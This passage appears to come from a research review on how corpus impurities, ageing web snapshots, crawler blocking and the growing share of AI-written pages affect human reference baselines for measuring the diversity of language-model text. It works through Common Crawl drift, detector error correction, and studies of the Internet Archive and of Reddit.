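Text from before 2022 was not all human either. Speer acknowledged that wordfreq's sources had always contained spam, but called it "manageable and often identifiable". Many readers of Speer's note thought this too generous. One argued on Hacker News that the web was already polluted by writing aimed at search engines, with repeated keywords and single-sentence paragraphs. Slashdot readers pointed to spam in broken, apparently translated English and to "article spinners", programs that reword articles from other sites.

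Repeated keywords lower vocabulary measures such as MTLD, while spinning can raise them because the software swaps ordinary words for odd ones. In one spun report on an ice hockey match, a player finished with two "aims" instead of two goals. A collection of spun articles can therefore look varied while repeating the same few stories.

Some automatic writing was legitimate and done openly. A program called Lsjbot wrote millions of short articles, mostly on species and places, for the Swedish, Cebuano and Waray editions of Wikipedia. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, and companies were selling marketing copy from GPT-3 well before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A cut-off at that release therefore excludes most chatbot text but does not guarantee that people wrote the rest.

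Some of the older impurities were very common. When Speer first added Reddit to wordfreq in 2016, she found that most of its Italian comments were spam and most of its Japanese ones came from English speakers learning the language, according to ConceptNet's *wordfreq 1.4*. She used only the English comments in that version. Later versions included Reddit for both languages, but by then Italian had six other sources and Japanese had four, so trimming could remove Reddit's figure for a word when it alone was an outlier.

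Duplicates are another common impurity. They make up about half the documents in RedPajama, a large open corpus for training models. Duplication affects some measures much more than others. If a corpus of 1,000 texts consists of 500 different texts with two copies of each, only one in 999 pairs is identical, so a mean pairwise cosine of 0.050 among the different texts would rise to about 0.051. But the compression ratio would roughly double if the program compressed the whole file and could find repeats anywhere in it.

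Corpus builders sometimes kept low-quality text on purpose. *Detecting Spam Corpora* (2012) describes a method for removing computer-generated text from web corpora, tested on pages about loans and on fake scientific articles. It also reports the rapid growth of content farms, sites full of repetitive articles that promote products or raise a page's search ranking. The researchers kept these articles because the sentences were correct and meaningful.

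Defenders of old corpora can reply that a fixed impurity distorts comparisons over time less than a growing one. Suppose 10 per cent of a frozen corpus is filler that scores 70 for variety, while the human text scores 100, so the whole corpus scores 97. A model that scores 80 then appears to be 17 points below human text instead of 20, but this 3-point error is the same every year and cancels out when researchers compare successive models. In an updated corpus, the error grows with the share of low-scoring text.

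The reply works for a single frozen corpus but not for a trend fitted to the years before 2022, because the impurities were changing during those years too. If content farms made web text more repetitive between 2012 and 2022, a reference projected from those years would extend that trend into the present as if it were a change in human writing. Platform changes can have similar effects. *Long-term word frequency dynamics derived from Twitter are corrupted* (2020) found faults in long-run word counts from Twitter years before chatbots became common, and linked them to changes in internet platforms' data formats over time.

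### How archives decay

An old corpus is useful only if its text is still available and unchanged. The date printed on a web page is poor evidence that the text is unchanged. Web pages go about 100 days on average before someone changes their content, according to GZERO Media's *No, the internet isn't forever, and that's a bad thing*. A researcher who collects a 2019 article in 2026 may therefore get paragraphs that a model rewrote in 2025. A copy saved in 2019 avoids this problem. For the same reason, the August 2022 Wikipedia file is a safer reference than the live articles.

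Text can also be older than its posting date. A Slashdot reader who checks forums for spam described bots that repost other people's messages, some ten years old, to make new accounts look genuine. An updated reference that includes such posts would assign human writing to the wrong year.

One participant in the discussion of Graham-Cumming's site wished that someone had cryptographically timestamped all available data in about 2015. To timestamp a file, an archivist computes a short code from it, called a hash, and publishes the code on a known date. Even a small change to the file would produce a different code, so a matching code proves that the file existed in that form by that date, although it doesn't prove that a person wrote it.

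Many pages disappear. GZERO Media cites a Pew Research Center study in which nearly 40 per cent of the web pages available in 2013 were gone about ten years later, and a Harvard study in which at least a quarter of more than 2.5 million links in *New York Times* articles were dead. At Pew's rate, a list of 1,000 pages made in 2022 would have about 600 working links in 2032. The remaining pages would probably include too many from large organisations that maintain their sites. A corpus rebuilt from the list would then have a different mix of texts from the original, just as the Bank of English's mix changed when its share of fiction fell.

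The record of these projects is incomplete. *The New Pre-Nuclear Steel* (2025) notes that Graham-Cumming's original tweet comparing old text to steel is no longer available. ConceptNet's *wordfreq*, the blog post that introduced the library, lost its images when the project changed its blogging software.

Legal limits can make a corpus unusable even when the files survive. Twitter's *Developer Agreement* gave developers a non-transferable licence that the company could revoke. Speer stayed within Twitter's rules by publishing word statistics without the tweets. The counts remain free to use, but nobody can calculate MTLD or mean pairwise cosine from them, because both measures need whole texts. Twitter still holds the tweets and could sell access to a well-funded archive, but Card's *The Gradual Disappearance of Twitter* points out that this option lasts only as long as the company does.

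Copyright creates a similar problem for books. *Massively More Training Text* reports that Books3, a collection used to train several language models, is no longer legally available. Harvard has since released nearly a million copyright-free books, about five times as many as Books3 contained. Researchers can legally share them, and the originals are far too old for a model to have written them. Their age also makes them a poor guide to how people write today, so differences between a model's output and these books would partly reflect decades of change in the language.

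## Web training corpora from 2013 to 2025: how a snapshot ages

Even a fairly recent corpus can be a poor guide to current writing. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured how much web text changed in about a decade. They split FineWeb-Edu (which runs to 2025), Nemotron-CC (to 2024) and DCLM-Baseline (to 2022) by year and compared each year with 2013. All three are large collections built for training language models from Common Crawl, a public archive of repeated, dated crawls of the web. Each team filtered the pages differently, so a trend that appears in all three is unlikely to come from one team's filter.

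In all three, the median document grew longer and the text became easier to compress. The mix of words, parts of speech and subjects moved further from 2013 in almost every year, and so did the average embedding. These changes began long before ChatGPT. Average page scores from the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM quality filters hardly changed, so a shift in quality does not seem to explain these trends.

Years here refer to when Common Crawl fetched a page, which may be long after it was written. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) matched Wikipedia text in training corpora to dated versions of the articles and found that crawls from 2023 contained many versions from as far back as 2016. Old pages make the measured drift smaller than the change in new writing. If 40 per cent of a later crawl resembled the 2013 crawl and the rest was new, the later crawl's average embedding would be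 only 60 per cent as far from the 2013 average as that of the new text alone.

### Drift in location and drift in spread

A collection's embeddings can all shift to a new location, as when people take up new subjects, or they can crowd together or spread out. Thomas and colleagues measured the shift as the straight-line distance between each year's average embedding and that of 2013. They measured crowding as the average distance from each document to its tenth-nearest neighbour. With both versions of the Qwen encoder, the change in neighbour distance was less than 10 per cent of the shift.

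The shift within a single corpus reached roughly the distance between DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC in 2013, and half the distance between FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline. Choosing the wrong year could therefore distort a distance measure as much as choosing a differently filtered corpus.

A frozen web reference may thus age faster for measures of distance from human text, such as MAUVE, than for measures of spread. But even a small change in spread could be large compared with the difference in spread between human and model text. Suppose the average embedding moved by 0.20 and the average distance between neighbours changed by 0.015. If neighbours in model text were only 0.03 closer together than in human text, ageing could change the measured narrowing by half.

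Neighbour distance also does not determine mean pairwise cosine, which is roughly the squared length of the average embedding. The effect of a shift depends on its direction. If an average embedding of length 0.30 moves by 0.10 without changing length, the mean cosine stays at 0.09, but if it moves 0.10 directly away from the origin, the mean cosine rises to 0.16 and the reference looks much less varied.

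### Compressibility and document length

Human web text became more compressible, so not every measure of variety stayed constant. Thomas and colleagues divided compressed size by original size, the inverse of the compression ratio defined earlier. Their figure fell, which means the compression ratio rose and the text looked less varied. On this measure, AI text would show more narrowing against a 2013 reference than against a 2025 one.

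A small drift in the human reference could change the result of some comparisons. *CurLL* (2025), which also divides compressed size by original size, reports 30.77 to 35.60 per cent for synthetic text aimed at children up to the age of ten and 37.79 per cent for English Wikipedia. The smallest gap is 2.19 percentage points, and it would disappear if the human figure fell by that amount.

Longer documents may account for part of the rise in compressibility. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) reports a compression ratio of 2.62 for 500 news articles averaging 452 words, and 2.37 for the first three sentences of the same articles. Among summaries of similar length, GPT-4's had a ratio of 2.36 and journalists' had 2.28. Shortening the articles therefore changed the ratio about three times as much as replacing journalists with GPT-4 did.

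The effect of length on compressibility may level off. In *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) compressed texts repeatedly, adding one sentence each time. Human texts stopped becoming more compressible after about 20 sentences, while model texts kept doing so. If most web documents were already longer than that in 2013, their further growth would explain little of any change in compressibility. Cutting every document to the same number of words before compressing it would separate the effect of length from other changes.

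Hadad and colleagues also used a frozen reference. They compared posts from early 2026 on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, with Reddit posts from before 2018, a cut-off they chose to limit AI text. At some lengths, the agents' posts were slightly less compressible than the human ones, whereas when people and models continued the same passages, the model text was more compressible. They suggest that short posts and prompts for a casual style may explain the difference. Ageing probably doesn't explain it, because if Reddit followed the wider web, human posts from 2026 would be more compressible than the old ones, and the agents' posts would look even more varied beside them.

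### The wider crawl of 2017

In all three corpora, the mix of subjects changed most sharply in 2017. The number of websites doubled in FineWeb-Edu that year and tripled in the other two. The likely cause was a change in how Common Crawl collected pages. Its *January 2017 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2017) announced the addition of pages within two links of the top million domains on a list from the web-ranking service Alexa.

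Common Crawl searched more sites for pages during 2017. According to its crawl notices, it added pages near the home pages of the top 8 million hosts, or individual sites, in March, 16 million in April and 50 million in July. The number had reached 80 million by October (Nagel, 2017). Successive crawls also came to share fewer pages. About 56 per cent of the addresses in the April crawl were also in March's, but only 3 per cent of those in October's were in September's.

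The wider crawl changed the mix of sources. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) processed 114 Common Crawl releases from 2013 to 2024 and found that the shares of text from Wikipedia and from a set of news sites both dropped sharply in 2017.

As with the Bank of English, such a change in collection can look like a change in language. Suppose pages from well-known sites score 100 for variety and pages from obscure ones score 80. If the obscure sites' share rises from 10 to 40 per cent, the average falls from 98 to 92, although nobody writes differently. A model that scores 85 would then be 7 points below the human average instead of 13. Researchers can test for this by recalculating the scores using only sites that appear in both years. If the fall disappears, it came from the added sites.

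A reference projected from the web text of 2013 to 2022 would include the effect of this wider crawl. Collection changed again in March 2025, when Common Crawl raised the size at which it cuts off pages from 1 to 5 mebibytes. Few pages reach either limit, so the median length would barely change, but the longest documents can now be several times longer.

### Models trained on a single year

Thomas and colleagues then tested whether the drift affects how well a model predicts text. For each year of each corpus, they trained a separate model with 411 million parameters (its adjustable numbers) on about 8.2 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They measured each model's loss on text from each year. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a lower loss means better prediction.

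If L(s,t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on year s, then

excess loss = L(s,t) − L(t,t)

The subtraction corrects for differences in how hard each year's text is to predict. If the loss on text from 2022 were 3.10 for a model trained on 2014 text and 3.00 for a model trained on 2022 text, the excess loss would be 0.10.

Excess loss grew with the gap between the training year and the test year. It was also larger when a model trained on an older year was tested on newer text than the other way round, probably because newer crawls still contain old pages. A model trained on a 2023 crawl has trained on some text from earlier years, but a 2013 crawl cannot contain words and events that came later.

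A single gap in a sentence shows how this produces an asymmetry. Suppose that in an old crawl the word "storm" fills the gap 99.9 per cent of the time and "pandemic" 0.1 per cent, while in a new crawl the shares are 70 and 30 per cent. If each model learns its own year's shares exactly, then

excess loss = Σ p_t · ln(p_t / p_s)

where p_t is a word's share in the test year and p_s its share in the training year. The old model's excess loss on the new text is 1.46, because it gives almost no probability to a word that is now common. The new model's excess loss on the old text is only 0.35, because it still expects "storm" most of the time.

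Li, Armandpour and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in models with 3 billion parameters that they updated monthly. With one updating method, average loss was higher than that of a model trained on all the months together, by 0.145 on later months and 0.082 on earlier ones. Their design favoured the earlier months because the models had already trained on them. The gap on later months was smaller for news sites (0.099) and Wikipedia (0.059). A reference limited to one kind of source may therefore age more slowly than a general crawl, partly because its mix of sites changes less.

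Excess loss measures how distant two sets of text are from each other, not how varied they are. More varied text is harder to predict, which raises L(t,t), but the subtraction removes that increase. The experiment therefore supports the finding that old web text grows distant from new text, but it does not show whether people's writing has become more or less varied.

An old reference can also skew rankings of models by distance, favouring those trained mainly on text from its own period, though it does not affect rankings by spread. Two tests of accuracy, neither of which measured diversity, suggest that the effect on rankings varies. Thomas and colleagues had 19 models identify the subjects of scientific papers from their titles. Llama 3.1 70B always had the highest average score across all past years, but a version of Qwen3 32B did best in 10 of the 11 years that followed.

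In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 search models on programming documentation from October 2024 and October 2025 and found much more stable rankings. The main source shrank by two thirds between those dates, but when models were ranked by the share of relevant documents they found, only one of the 91 pairs changed order. The rankings agreed less well, with a correlation of 0.69, when models were scored on how fully their results covered the facts needed for an answer.

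### The rise in AI text

Thomas and colleagues also ran an AI-text detector on FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC. The estimated probability of AI text was flat until ChatGPT's release, then rose sharply. The frequency of four phrases associated with chatbots, including "delve" and "rich tapestry", followed the same pattern. DCLM-Baseline ends too early to show the rise. The flat period is somewhat reassuring about the detector, because years of change in human writing had not raised its estimates.

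AI text cannot explain trends that began almost a decade earlier, but it may have accelerated them. Hadad and colleagues found that model text was more compressible than human text of similar length when both continued the same passages. Adding such text to a crawl would increase its compressibility, which was already rising. A rise in compressibility after 2022 therefore reflects both ageing and contamination.

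### References that are also training data

Developers have already trained models on most large public corpora, which is a further drawback of using them as frozen references. Cheng and colleagues list Pythia and GPT-J among the models trained on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte public collection, and OLMo and LLaMA among those trained on C4, a filtered crawl from April 2019. Developers also commonly train on many or all past Common Crawl releases at once.

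The date of a training snapshot matters when researchers use a model's probabilities to judge how predictable a text is. The usual measure is perplexity, e raised to the power of the loss, which is low for predictable text. Cheng and colleagues calculated it for monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023. For models trained on the Pile, perplexity dropped noticeably around March 2020, the date of the Pile's copy of Wikipedia.

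A model's stated training dates do not reliably show which reference years this affects. The training data for the RedPajama models included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the models' perplexity was lowest on versions from around mid-2019. More than 80 per cent of the Wikipedia documents in that data were versions from before 2023, and many of these came from older crawls.

If low perplexity counts as a lack of variety, a scoring model that has already trained on the human reference makes that reference look less varied, and the measured narrowing is too small. Suppose new human text has a perplexity of 20 and a model's output has 10, a gap of 10. If the scoring model had trained on the frozen reference, and the reference's perplexity was 16 as a result, the gap would be only 6. Switching to an updated reference would then make people seem to have become less predictable, when the only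 difference was what the scoring model had trained on.

Researchers could instead score both references with a model trained on neither, such as one trained only on 2019 text. Newer text would probably still look less predictable, because models predict text from later years less well than text from earlier years. Measures calculated directly from the words, such as MTLD, avoid both problems because they use no model probabilities.

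Older snapshots are still affected by how developers selected the text. Li, Armandpour and colleagues left out the last filtering step of DCLM-Baseline, a classifier whose training examples included text generated by models such as GPT-4. If that classifier favours pages that resemble those examples, even the 2013 part of DCLM-Baseline is human text chosen partly because it resembles model output.

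## Common Crawl from 2019 to 2026: how much AI text an updated reference takes in

A researcher who replaces an old Common Crawl snapshot with a recent one gets current writing, but also the AI text published since 2022. Visokay and colleagues estimated the AI share in all 71 crawls since January 2019, including the 24 per cent for August 2026 used in earlier examples. They sampled 5.1 million pages from about 506,000 domains and counted a page as AI text if a model had written or edited it.

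The share rose by 0.2 percentage points a year up to February 2023, by 4.6 points a year until January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year until August 2026. In the earlier example, where human text scores 100 for variety and a model scores 80, contamination rising by 8.1 points a year shrinks the measured gap by about 1.6 points a year.

### Correcting for detector errors

These figures depend on detectors, which miss some AI text and wrongly flag some human text. Visokay and colleagues used two detectors, Open Pangram and Binoculars. Open Pangram is a language model trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing. Binoculars, which they ran only on pages containing English, flags text that is unusually predictable to language models.

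To correct the results, they needed a detector's specificity, the share of human text it leaves unflagged, and its sensitivity, the share of AI text it flags. They estimated specificity from the 30 crawls before January 2022, when the web held very little AI text and nearly every flag was a mistake. Open Pangram flagged 4.5 per cent of English-only pages in those crawls, a specificity of 95.5 per cent. They estimated sensitivity from test collections of known origin. In one of these, Open Pangram flagged 72 per cent of the English AI texts.

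In its simplest form, the correction is

c = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If Open Pangram flagged 27 per cent of English pages, c would be (0.27 + 0.955 − 1) / (0.72 + 0.955 − 1), or 33 per cent. Visokay and colleagues' statistical model estimates the error rates and the AI share together, and lets specificity vary with language, page length, domain type and number of incoming links. Allowing for language matters because Open Pangram wrongly flagged 28.5 per cent of old pages that combined English with another language.

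An updated reference therefore still needs old text, to measure how often a detector mistakes human writing for AI. The old pages seem to have been written by people. Pangram 4, a commercial detector, flagged only 2 of 20,100 as AI, and neither was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

A less secure assumption is that the detectors' error rates changed only once, after 2021. The range published by Visokay and colleagues, 22.9 to 24.4 per cent, holds only if this is right. A rise in flags could come from more AI text or from people writing more like chatbots, which would lower specificity. When Visokay and colleagues let specificity change from crawl to crawl in a small pilot, the estimate for the latest crawls fell to between 9 and 22 per cent. When they allowed no change in either error rate, it rose to 27.7 per cent, though that version fitted the data much worse.

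The second detector, Binoculars, does little to resolve the uncertainty. It flagged only 8 to 13 per cent of the recent pages that Open Pangram flagged, but it may be missing text from newer models. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) built test websites with GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and its Binoculars-based system identified none of them. If Open Pangram also misses more text from newer models, the true AI share could be above 24 per cent.

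### All pages and newly published pages

A second estimate looks much lower. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran Open Pangram on 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 crawls. They found significant signs of AI writing or editing in 10 per cent of the July 2026 pages. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the figure was 35 per cent.

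The two percentages are compatible because a crawl contains pages of all ages. If the detector flags 35 per cent of new pages and 1 per cent of old ones, it will flag 10 per cent overall when about a quarter of the pages are new.

A researcher who wants to know how people write now has good reason to use only new pages, but this raises the share of AI text from 10 to 35 per cent. If the true gap is 20 points, the measured gap then falls from 18 points to 13. The 35 per cent figure covers everything published since late 2022, so the share may be higher in pages from the past year alone.

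Keeping the old pages lowers the share of AI text in the crawl but adds human writing that has aged. Suppose people's writing scored 106 for diversity before ChatGPT and has scored 100 since, while a model scores 80. If a quarter of the pages are new, and 35 per cent of those are AI text that also scores 80, the whole crawl scores 102.8 and the new pages alone score 93. The gap between the model and people writing now is 20 points, but it would be measured as 22.8 against the whole crawl and 13 against the new pages.

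Restricting a reference to new pages is also difficult. According to the methodology in Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, only 10 to 15 per cent of pages in a crawl sample carry a publication date in their code, and these pages are not a random subset of the web. They probably include many news articles and blog posts, and few product descriptions. The 35 per cent figure may therefore not apply to new pages in general, although a study of newly archived websites found the same figure. A reference of dated pages only would also have a different mix of genres from the whole crawl.

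Researchers also cannot keep AI text out by choosing sites that existed before ChatGPT. He and Govindan found 2,470 mostly machine-written sites among Bing's search results, and 67.6 per cent of them had a page in the Internet Archive from before 2023. Some were abandoned addresses that had been reused, while others had switched from human writing to AI text. Following the same sites over time controls for changes in the mix of sites but does not prevent contamination.

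### Why the estimates for English pages differ

Visokay and colleagues estimated that 32.8 per cent of English-only pages contained AI text in August 2026, more than three times the 10 per cent that Bestvater and colleagues reported for July. Both teams used Open Pangram on Common Crawl, so the difference must come mainly from other parts of their methods.

The two studies counted different pages. Visokay and colleagues included only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, about 58 per cent of those in the archive. If 58 per cent of English pages were also that long, and the shorter ones contained no detectable AI text, 32.8 per cent of the longer English pages would be about 19 per cent of all English pages. Bestvater and colleagues may also have included pages that combine English with another language, for which Visokay and colleagues estimated 20.2 per cent. Including those would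 lower the 19 per cent to about 16.

The teams also ran the detector on different parts of web pages. Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text of each page, whereas Bestvater and colleagues used all the body text, which can include menus and footers. The detector may be less likely to flag an AI article when this extra text surrounds it.

The thresholds differed too. Open Pangram scores each text from 0 to 1. Bestvater and colleagues flagged pages at 0.2 or above, which they chose to match a commercial version of the detector. Visokay and colleagues set their threshold so that the detector would wrongly flag 1 per cent of human texts in a test collection. On web pages from before ChatGPT, Bestvater's procedure flagged about 1 per cent and Visokay's flagged 4.5 per cent of English-only pages, although the difference in extracted text may explain part of this gap.

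Error correction accounts for less of the gap. Bestvater and colleagues did not correct their figure, but with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent and a sensitivity of 72 per cent, the formula would raise it from 10 to 12.7 per cent. Weighting should make little difference, because Visokay and colleagues sampled more pages from well-linked domains but reweighted the results to represent the whole crawl, while Bestvater and colleagues drew pages at random.

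Visokay and colleagues estimate that Open Pangram would flag 13 to 19 per cent of all English pages if it received the unextracted text, but they do not show the calculation. The 10 per cent figure lies below this range, not within it as they write, which leaves a gap of 3 to 9 percentage points unexplained. Running both procedures on the same pages would show where the gap comes from.

Until someone does that, the better figure for a given reference depends on how its compilers built it. If they extracted the main text and dropped short pages, as Visokay and colleagues did, an AI share near 33 per cent is more plausible than 10. A true gap of 20 points would shrink to 13.4 at a 33 per cent share and to 18 at 10 per cent.

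### Where the AI text is

Contamination varies widely between kinds of site. The table gives Visokay and colleagues' estimates for August 2026 and the effect each would have on a true gap of 20 points if the AI text scored the same as the model under test. They ranked domains by PageRank, which measures how many links a domain receives and how important the linking domains are.

| Pages | Share with AI text (%) | Measured gap |
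|---|---|---|
| Most linked-to domains | 11.6 | 17.7 |
| Least linked-to domains | 27.5 | 14.5 |
| .com | 29.5 | 14.1 |
| .org | 14.6 | 17.1 |
| .edu | 6.1 | 18.8 |
| .gov | 5.8 | 18.8 |
| English only | 32.8 | 13.4 |
| No English | 17.0 | 16.6 |

Differences in language, page length and links do not fully explain the contrast between domain types. When Visokay and colleagues gave every type the same mix of these, the estimate was still 26.4 per cent for .com and 7.5 per cent for .gov. Bestvater and colleagues found a similar pattern at lower levels in the first half of 2026, with 9.4 per cent for .com, 4.6 per cent for .org and about 1 per cent each for .edu and .gov. The order, with .com highest, then .org, then .edu and .gov, is therefore more certain than the percentages.

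Updated references could mislead a study that compares languages, because English pages contain more AI text. If a model's diversity were equally far below that of human writers in English and in other languages, the measured gap would be smaller in English. The difference between the measured gaps would also grow, since the AI share of English-only pages has risen by 10.8 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.8 for pages without English. The AI share in other languages is uncertain. Open Pangram caught only 36 per cent of non-English AI text in tests, and Visokay and colleagues' estimate ranged from 13.3 to 18.4 per cent depending on their assumptions about detector errors.

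AI text is also more common on long pages. It appeared on 30.2 per cent of pages with 300 words or more, but on 15.2 per cent of those with fewer than 150. This affects word frequencies, which depend on the share of words rather than the share of pages. If short, medium and long pages averaged 100, 225 and 800 words, pages with AI text would supply about 28 per cent of the crawl's words, although they make up 24 per cent of its pages.

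### The cost of choosing cleaner sites

Building the reference only from .gov, .edu or heavily linked sites would exclude the least linked-to tier, which holds 90 per cent of all domains. Visokay and colleagues' examples from the two lowest tiers include a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. Without such sites, the reference would lose many subjects and ways of writing that rarely appear on government or university sites.

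Limiting the reference to .gov sites could distort the result more than AI text does. In an invented example, human writing scores 100 for diversity across the whole web, 92 on .gov and 104 on the least linked-to sites, while a model scores 80. The true gap for the whole web is 20 points. With the contamination shares in the table, the .gov reference would give a gap of 11.3 points and the least linked-to sites 17.4, so the cleaner reference would be less accurate. Neither team measured how varied human writing is on different kinds of site, so the real size of the distortion is unknown.

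Selecting sites by purpose may be a better compromise. He and Govindan found that personal and organisational sites were rarely machine-written throughout. Among mostly machine-written sites from Common Crawl, 79.6 per cent had a clear financial purpose, such as selling services or carrying advertisements, compared with 59.9 per cent of other sites. A researcher could keep the rabbit breeder's personal pages and drop sites built to earn advertising money. That would still exclude much human commercial writing. He and Govindan also used a language model to sort the sites, so the sorting would need checking.

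Another option is to keep every kind of site and apply the earlier correction for averages to each kind separately, which would bring the small sites' gap from 17.4 points back to 24. Removing flagged pages is also possible, but it would introduce other errors.

### Sites that block crawlers

The make-up of a new crawl also depends on which sites allow it. Site owners use a file called robots.txt to tell each crawler, by name, which parts of the site it may visit. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, follows these instructions. But *terms.txt* (2026) points out that the format cannot distinguish between purposes such as training and indexing. An owner who blocks CCBot because they object to AI training also removes the site from an archive that linguists use.

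Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that 9.5 per cent of the million most visited websites blocked CCBot in August and September 2025. Among about 15,000 sites that people had shared on Twitter, around 3 per cent blocked it in September 2022. Explicit rules are more common among the largest sites. Known Agents' *What is CCBot?* reports that 25 per cent of the top sites it tracked in October 2026 had rules for the crawler, though a rule need not block the whole site.

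Blocking is much rarer on ordinary sites. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) compared 10,000 domains drawn at random from the official Slovak register with the domains in recent Common Crawl releases. Of the working sites missing from Common Crawl, 2.75 per cent blocked CCBot, compared with 0.35 per cent of those present. Most of the missing sites were therefore absent for some other reason. But in all five countries studied, popular sites opted out of AI training 3.6 to 13 times as often as others.

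Text from professional publishers is thus more likely than text from small sites to drop out of the reference. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, the larger collection from which FineWeb-Edu comes. News outlets rated high for factual reporting supplied 0.46 per cent of the text in 2020 and 0.26 per cent in 2025. Blocking probably contributed to the fall, though the comparison does not establish the cause. In 2025, 55.4 per cent of these outlets barred OpenAI's crawler, compared with 3.7 per cent of those rated low. News was a small part of the collection in both years.

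As with the wider crawl of 2017, such a change in the mix of sites can move the baseline even without any AI text. If the sites that leave are more varied than the rest, a model's diversity will appear closer to that of people. If they are less varied, the gap will appear larger.

Losing well-linked sites could also raise the AI share, because those sites contain less AI text. This effect seems small so far. Visokay and colleagues attribute only 1.4 points of the 21.7-point rise since December 2021 to the two least linked-to tiers making up a larger share of pages. Their calculation would not detect machine-written sites replacing human-written ones within the same tier.

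Companies such as Cloudflare deliver pages for many websites and can block crawlers themselves, which leaves no trace in robots.txt. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) warns that the resulting gaps in web samples are not random, because they depend on which delivery company a site uses. In *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), 18.0 per cent of reputable news sites appeared to block an Anthropic crawler in this way, compared with 10.2 per cent of misinformation sites. One company's settings can also affect many sites through robots.txt. Of the 47 sites in Lawenda's Slovak sample that used a robots.txt file managed by Cloudflare, 46 were missing from Common Crawl.

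Common Crawl publishes counts of addresses, sites and languages for each release, but *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) observes that these counts do not model what the crawl is sampling. Older snapshots allow a more direct test of how blocking affects diversity. Over 20 per cent of the text that FineWeb-Edu collected before 2024 came from pages that their domains had closed to Common Crawl by August 2025. A researcher can remove those pages from an old snapshot and recalculate its diversity. If the score drops from 100 to 98.5, blocking alone could account for 1.5 points of any later decline, with no change in how people write.

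## The Internet Archive and Reddit: has online writing converged?

Whether a growing share of AI text makes the web more uniform depends on how much AI pages resemble one another and how much they resemble human ones. Dolezal and colleagues tested whether English web pages were more alike in months with more AI text. They used 33 monthly samples of pages that the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of web pages, first saved between August 2022 and May 2025.

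### New pages in the Internet Archive

The team aimed for 10,000 addresses a month and took only one from each host, so that large sites could not dominate. They kept the longest paragraph from each page and dropped pages where it had fewer than 100 words. A commercial detector, Pangram v3, estimated how much of the text a model had written or helped to write. The team used an encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, to turn each text into 384 numbers, then calculated the month's mean pairwise cosine from these.

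Pages were more alike in months with more AI text. The correlation was 0.47 (p = 0.004), so the AI score statistically accounts for about 22 per cent of the variation in similarity between months. AI-generated and AI-assisted pages were also 33 per cent more alike than the rest, with mean cosine similarities of 0.0701 and 0.0526 respectively.

Two other measures showed no significant link with AI text. The correlation was 0.24 for similarity of style (p = 0.17) and −0.02 for compressibility (p = 0.89). It is not entirely clear what either number measures, because Dolezal and colleagues describe both in two ways. In their results they refer to embeddings of writing style, but in their methods they compare sets of three-character sequences, which reflect vocabulary at least as much as style. The compression ratio they define in the results is also the inverse of the one in the methods.

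The lack of a significant correlation with style is weak evidence that style stayed varied. With 33 months of data, a correlation has to exceed about 0.34 to be significant, and the observed 0.24 for style is compatible with true values from about −0.11 to 0.54. For similarity of meaning, the range is about 0.15 to 0.70. These ranges overlap, so the study does not establish that meaning converged while style did not.

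### A baseline of four months

Only the samples from August to November 2022 predate ChatGPT's release, and four months are too few to show whether pages were already becoming more alike. Suppose similarity had been rising slowly since 2015 because more sites were using the same marketing templates. If that rise continued after 2022, it would correlate with the AI share, which was also rising, even if AI text had no effect on similarity.

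Dolezal and colleagues could have used a longer baseline, because their list of addresses went back to January 2022 and they had adapted a sampling method designed for the archive's whole history. They dated each page by when the archive first saved it, so a page written in 2015 could appear in a 2024 sample. The early months may also contain some undetected machine text, because Pangram v3 failed to detect output from two older OpenAI models that completed text instead of chatting.

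The comparison between AI pages and other pages is stronger evidence than the correlation because it does not depend on an earlier trend. But the difference may partly reflect subject matter. He and Govindan found that mostly machine-written sites were more often commercial, and pages that sell similar services would resemble one another whoever wrote them. Comparing AI and human pages from the same kinds of site would separate the effect of AI writing from that of subject matter.

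Even if AI pages are more alike, their effect on the whole web is small. By the mixture formula, an AI share of 35 per cent would raise the mean cosine from 0.0526 to 0.0584 at most, and could lower it. Random error could hide much of such a rise. For samples of more than 500 pages, Dolezal and colleagues estimated the mean from up to 10,000 random pairs. If the cosines of individual pairs had a standard deviation of 0.1, this shortcut alone would add a typical error of 0.001 to each month's score. The shortcut is unnecessary, because the exact mean over all pairs is

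H = (s·s − n) / [n(n − 1)]

where s is the sum of the n embeddings.

The overall mean could also rise entirely because of direct contamination, with no change in how people write. A separate monthly series for pages without AI text would test this, but Dolezal and colleagues give only a single average for those pages for the whole period.

### A convergence on Reddit that disappeared

Reddit offers a longer baseline. In August 2026 Fengming Liu reported that conservatives on Reddit had begun to write more alike after ChatGPT's release, while progressives had not. Liu (2026) withdrew the finding three months later in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact*. Both versions use 6,056,593 comments that 37,231 people posted in r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal between January 2019 and December 2025. Liu classified users' politics by their self-chosen labels.

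The original analysis fitted one straight line to monthly similarity before December 2022 and another after it:

similarity = α + βt + γ·post + δ·t·post

Here t is time, and "post" is 0 before December 2022 and 1 from then on. The coefficient γ is the jump at that date relative to the earlier trend. For right-leaning users in r/AskConservatives, γ was 0.0081.

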